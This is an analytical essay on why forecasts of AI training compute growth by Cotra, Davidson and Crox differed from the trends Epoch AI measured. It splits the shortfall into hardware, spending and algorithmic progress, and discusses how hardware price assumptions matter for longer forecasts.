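The two figures for what really happened are easy to reconcile. Alexander's total is 3.6-fold growth in FLOP times 3.0-fold growth in efficiency, and Epoch's component trends, when rounded, multiply to exactly the same number:

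1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7

He appears to have used the number of chips, their speed and the training time, while Crox used the measured growth in total compute. Epoch AI gets 4.17-fold annual growth when it measures compute directly, and 4.2-fold in a separate analysis of the years after 2018. Multiplying the trends in chip count, speed and training time gives less because Epoch AI lacks the chip count for some models and the training time for others. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.27-fold a year.

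The two forecasts, 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold a year, are harder to reconcile. Davidson's settings, as Crox lists them, have spending on training compute growing about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improving about 1.25-fold. Together these give about 2.4-fold, which leaves almost no room for better chips in the 2.5-fold forecast, and Crox notes that hardware efficiency grew only very slowly in the model. A hardware gain of 1.4-fold a year would raise 2.5 to 3.5, so most of the difference between the two forecasts may come from their assumptions about hardware.

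Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar. That is fair for Cotra, who assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so FLOP per dollar would grow 1.32-fold a year. It is less fair for the Davidson settings that Crox started from. Crox had to raise the growth of hardware research from 1% to 14% a year to make chips improve at the 35 to 60% a year he took from Epoch.

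Astral Codex Ten's account uses the number 3.6 for two different quantities. Epoch measured 3.6-fold yearly growth in FLOP, which excludes algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson forecast 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which includes it. Dividing their forecast by its 1.3-fold algorithmic part leaves about 2.8-fold growth in FLOP, so the forecasts of raw compute were somewhat low too.

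The next table splits each shortfall into its parts. The spending and hardware entries are estimates from the figures above. For Alexander's comparison, they use Cotra's halving time as a stand-in for the hardware forecast.

| Growth per year | Crox: forecast → actual | Share of shortfall | Alexander: forecast → actual | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.05 → 1.4 | 18% | 1.32 → 1.4 | 5% |
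| Spending and longer runs | 1.9 → 2.9 | 26% | 2.1 → 2.55 | 18% |
| Algorithms | 1.25 → 3.0 | 56% | 1.3 → 3.0 | 77% |
| Effective compute | 2.5 → 12 | | 3.6 → 10.7 | |

In Alexander's comparison, correcting only the hardware rate would raise the forecast from 3.6-fold to 3.8-fold growth a year, while correcting only the algorithms rate would raise it to 8.3-fold. Even the roughly 5% increase from hardware may be too high, because the 1.4 in the table is speed per chip. Speed per dollar grew more slowly in the same period, so on that measure Cotra's hardware forecast was slightly optimistic.

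### Why the algorithm estimate was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best one needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and the compute required had halved about every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, 1.3-fold a year or a halving roughly every 32 months, partly because researchers could not work directly on a system that nobody had built.

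Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the big savings, while progress at the frontier is faster because more savings remain to be found. Using Hernandez and Brown's rate without adjustment would have improved the forecast, but raised it only to about 4.7-fold a year.

Epoch's threefold figure is also uncertain, because algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chip speed. Critics argue that Epoch's method overstates this progress by counting savings on existing models that do not carry over to larger ones. Crox therefore used 1.5-fold in his conservative scenario. If 1.5-fold were right, actual growth in Alexander's comparison would be about 5.4-fold a year instead of 10.7, and hardware's share of the shortfall would rise from 5% to about 15%. The largest source of error would then be spending and longer runs.

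The dates also depend on more than growth rates. Alexander says that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model moves AGI to 2030. Crox reports that the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. He got to about 2030 by also cutting the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He justified the cut by estimating that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admits is hard to ground in data.

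### When small hardware errors add up

Assumptions about hardware prices explain little of why forecasts for the 2020s predicted dates that were too late, but their errors matter more in longer forecasts. Compared with a two-year halving in price, Cotra's 2.5-year halving makes FLOP per dollar 1.5 times too low after six years and eight times too low after 30. The superforecasters' 4.1-year halving makes it about three times too low after six years and 200 times too low after 30.

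Hardware also matters more once spending slows. Davidson's model caps the share of the world's computing that goes to training at 10%, and with its original settings the growth in FLOP falls to about 25% a year after 2029. Crox expected the real growth in spending to become hard to sustain around 2030, when the data centres for one leading company could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In his conservative scenario, compute grows only 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s. With chips improving 35% a year, a developer needs to spend just 11% more each year to keep up:

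1.5 / 1.35 ≈ 1.11

In that scenario, cheaper hardware accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and a forecast based on a CPU trend would be mostly wrong.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a version of this objection to Cotra's report, arguing that the whole model rested on the assumption that Moore's law continues indefinitely. Alexander replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption "didn't end up mattering very much". This is true only if AGI arrives while budgets are still growing several-fold a year. If it takes until the 2040s, most of the later growth in FLOP would have to come from cheaper chips, and the rate at which Cotra assumed chips would get cheaper would matter about as much as nostalgebraist thought.

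Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research also objected that Cotra used a single number for each trend instead of a range. A range for algorithmic progress would have mattered most for the early dates, and a range for hardware prices would probably have mattered most for the late ones.
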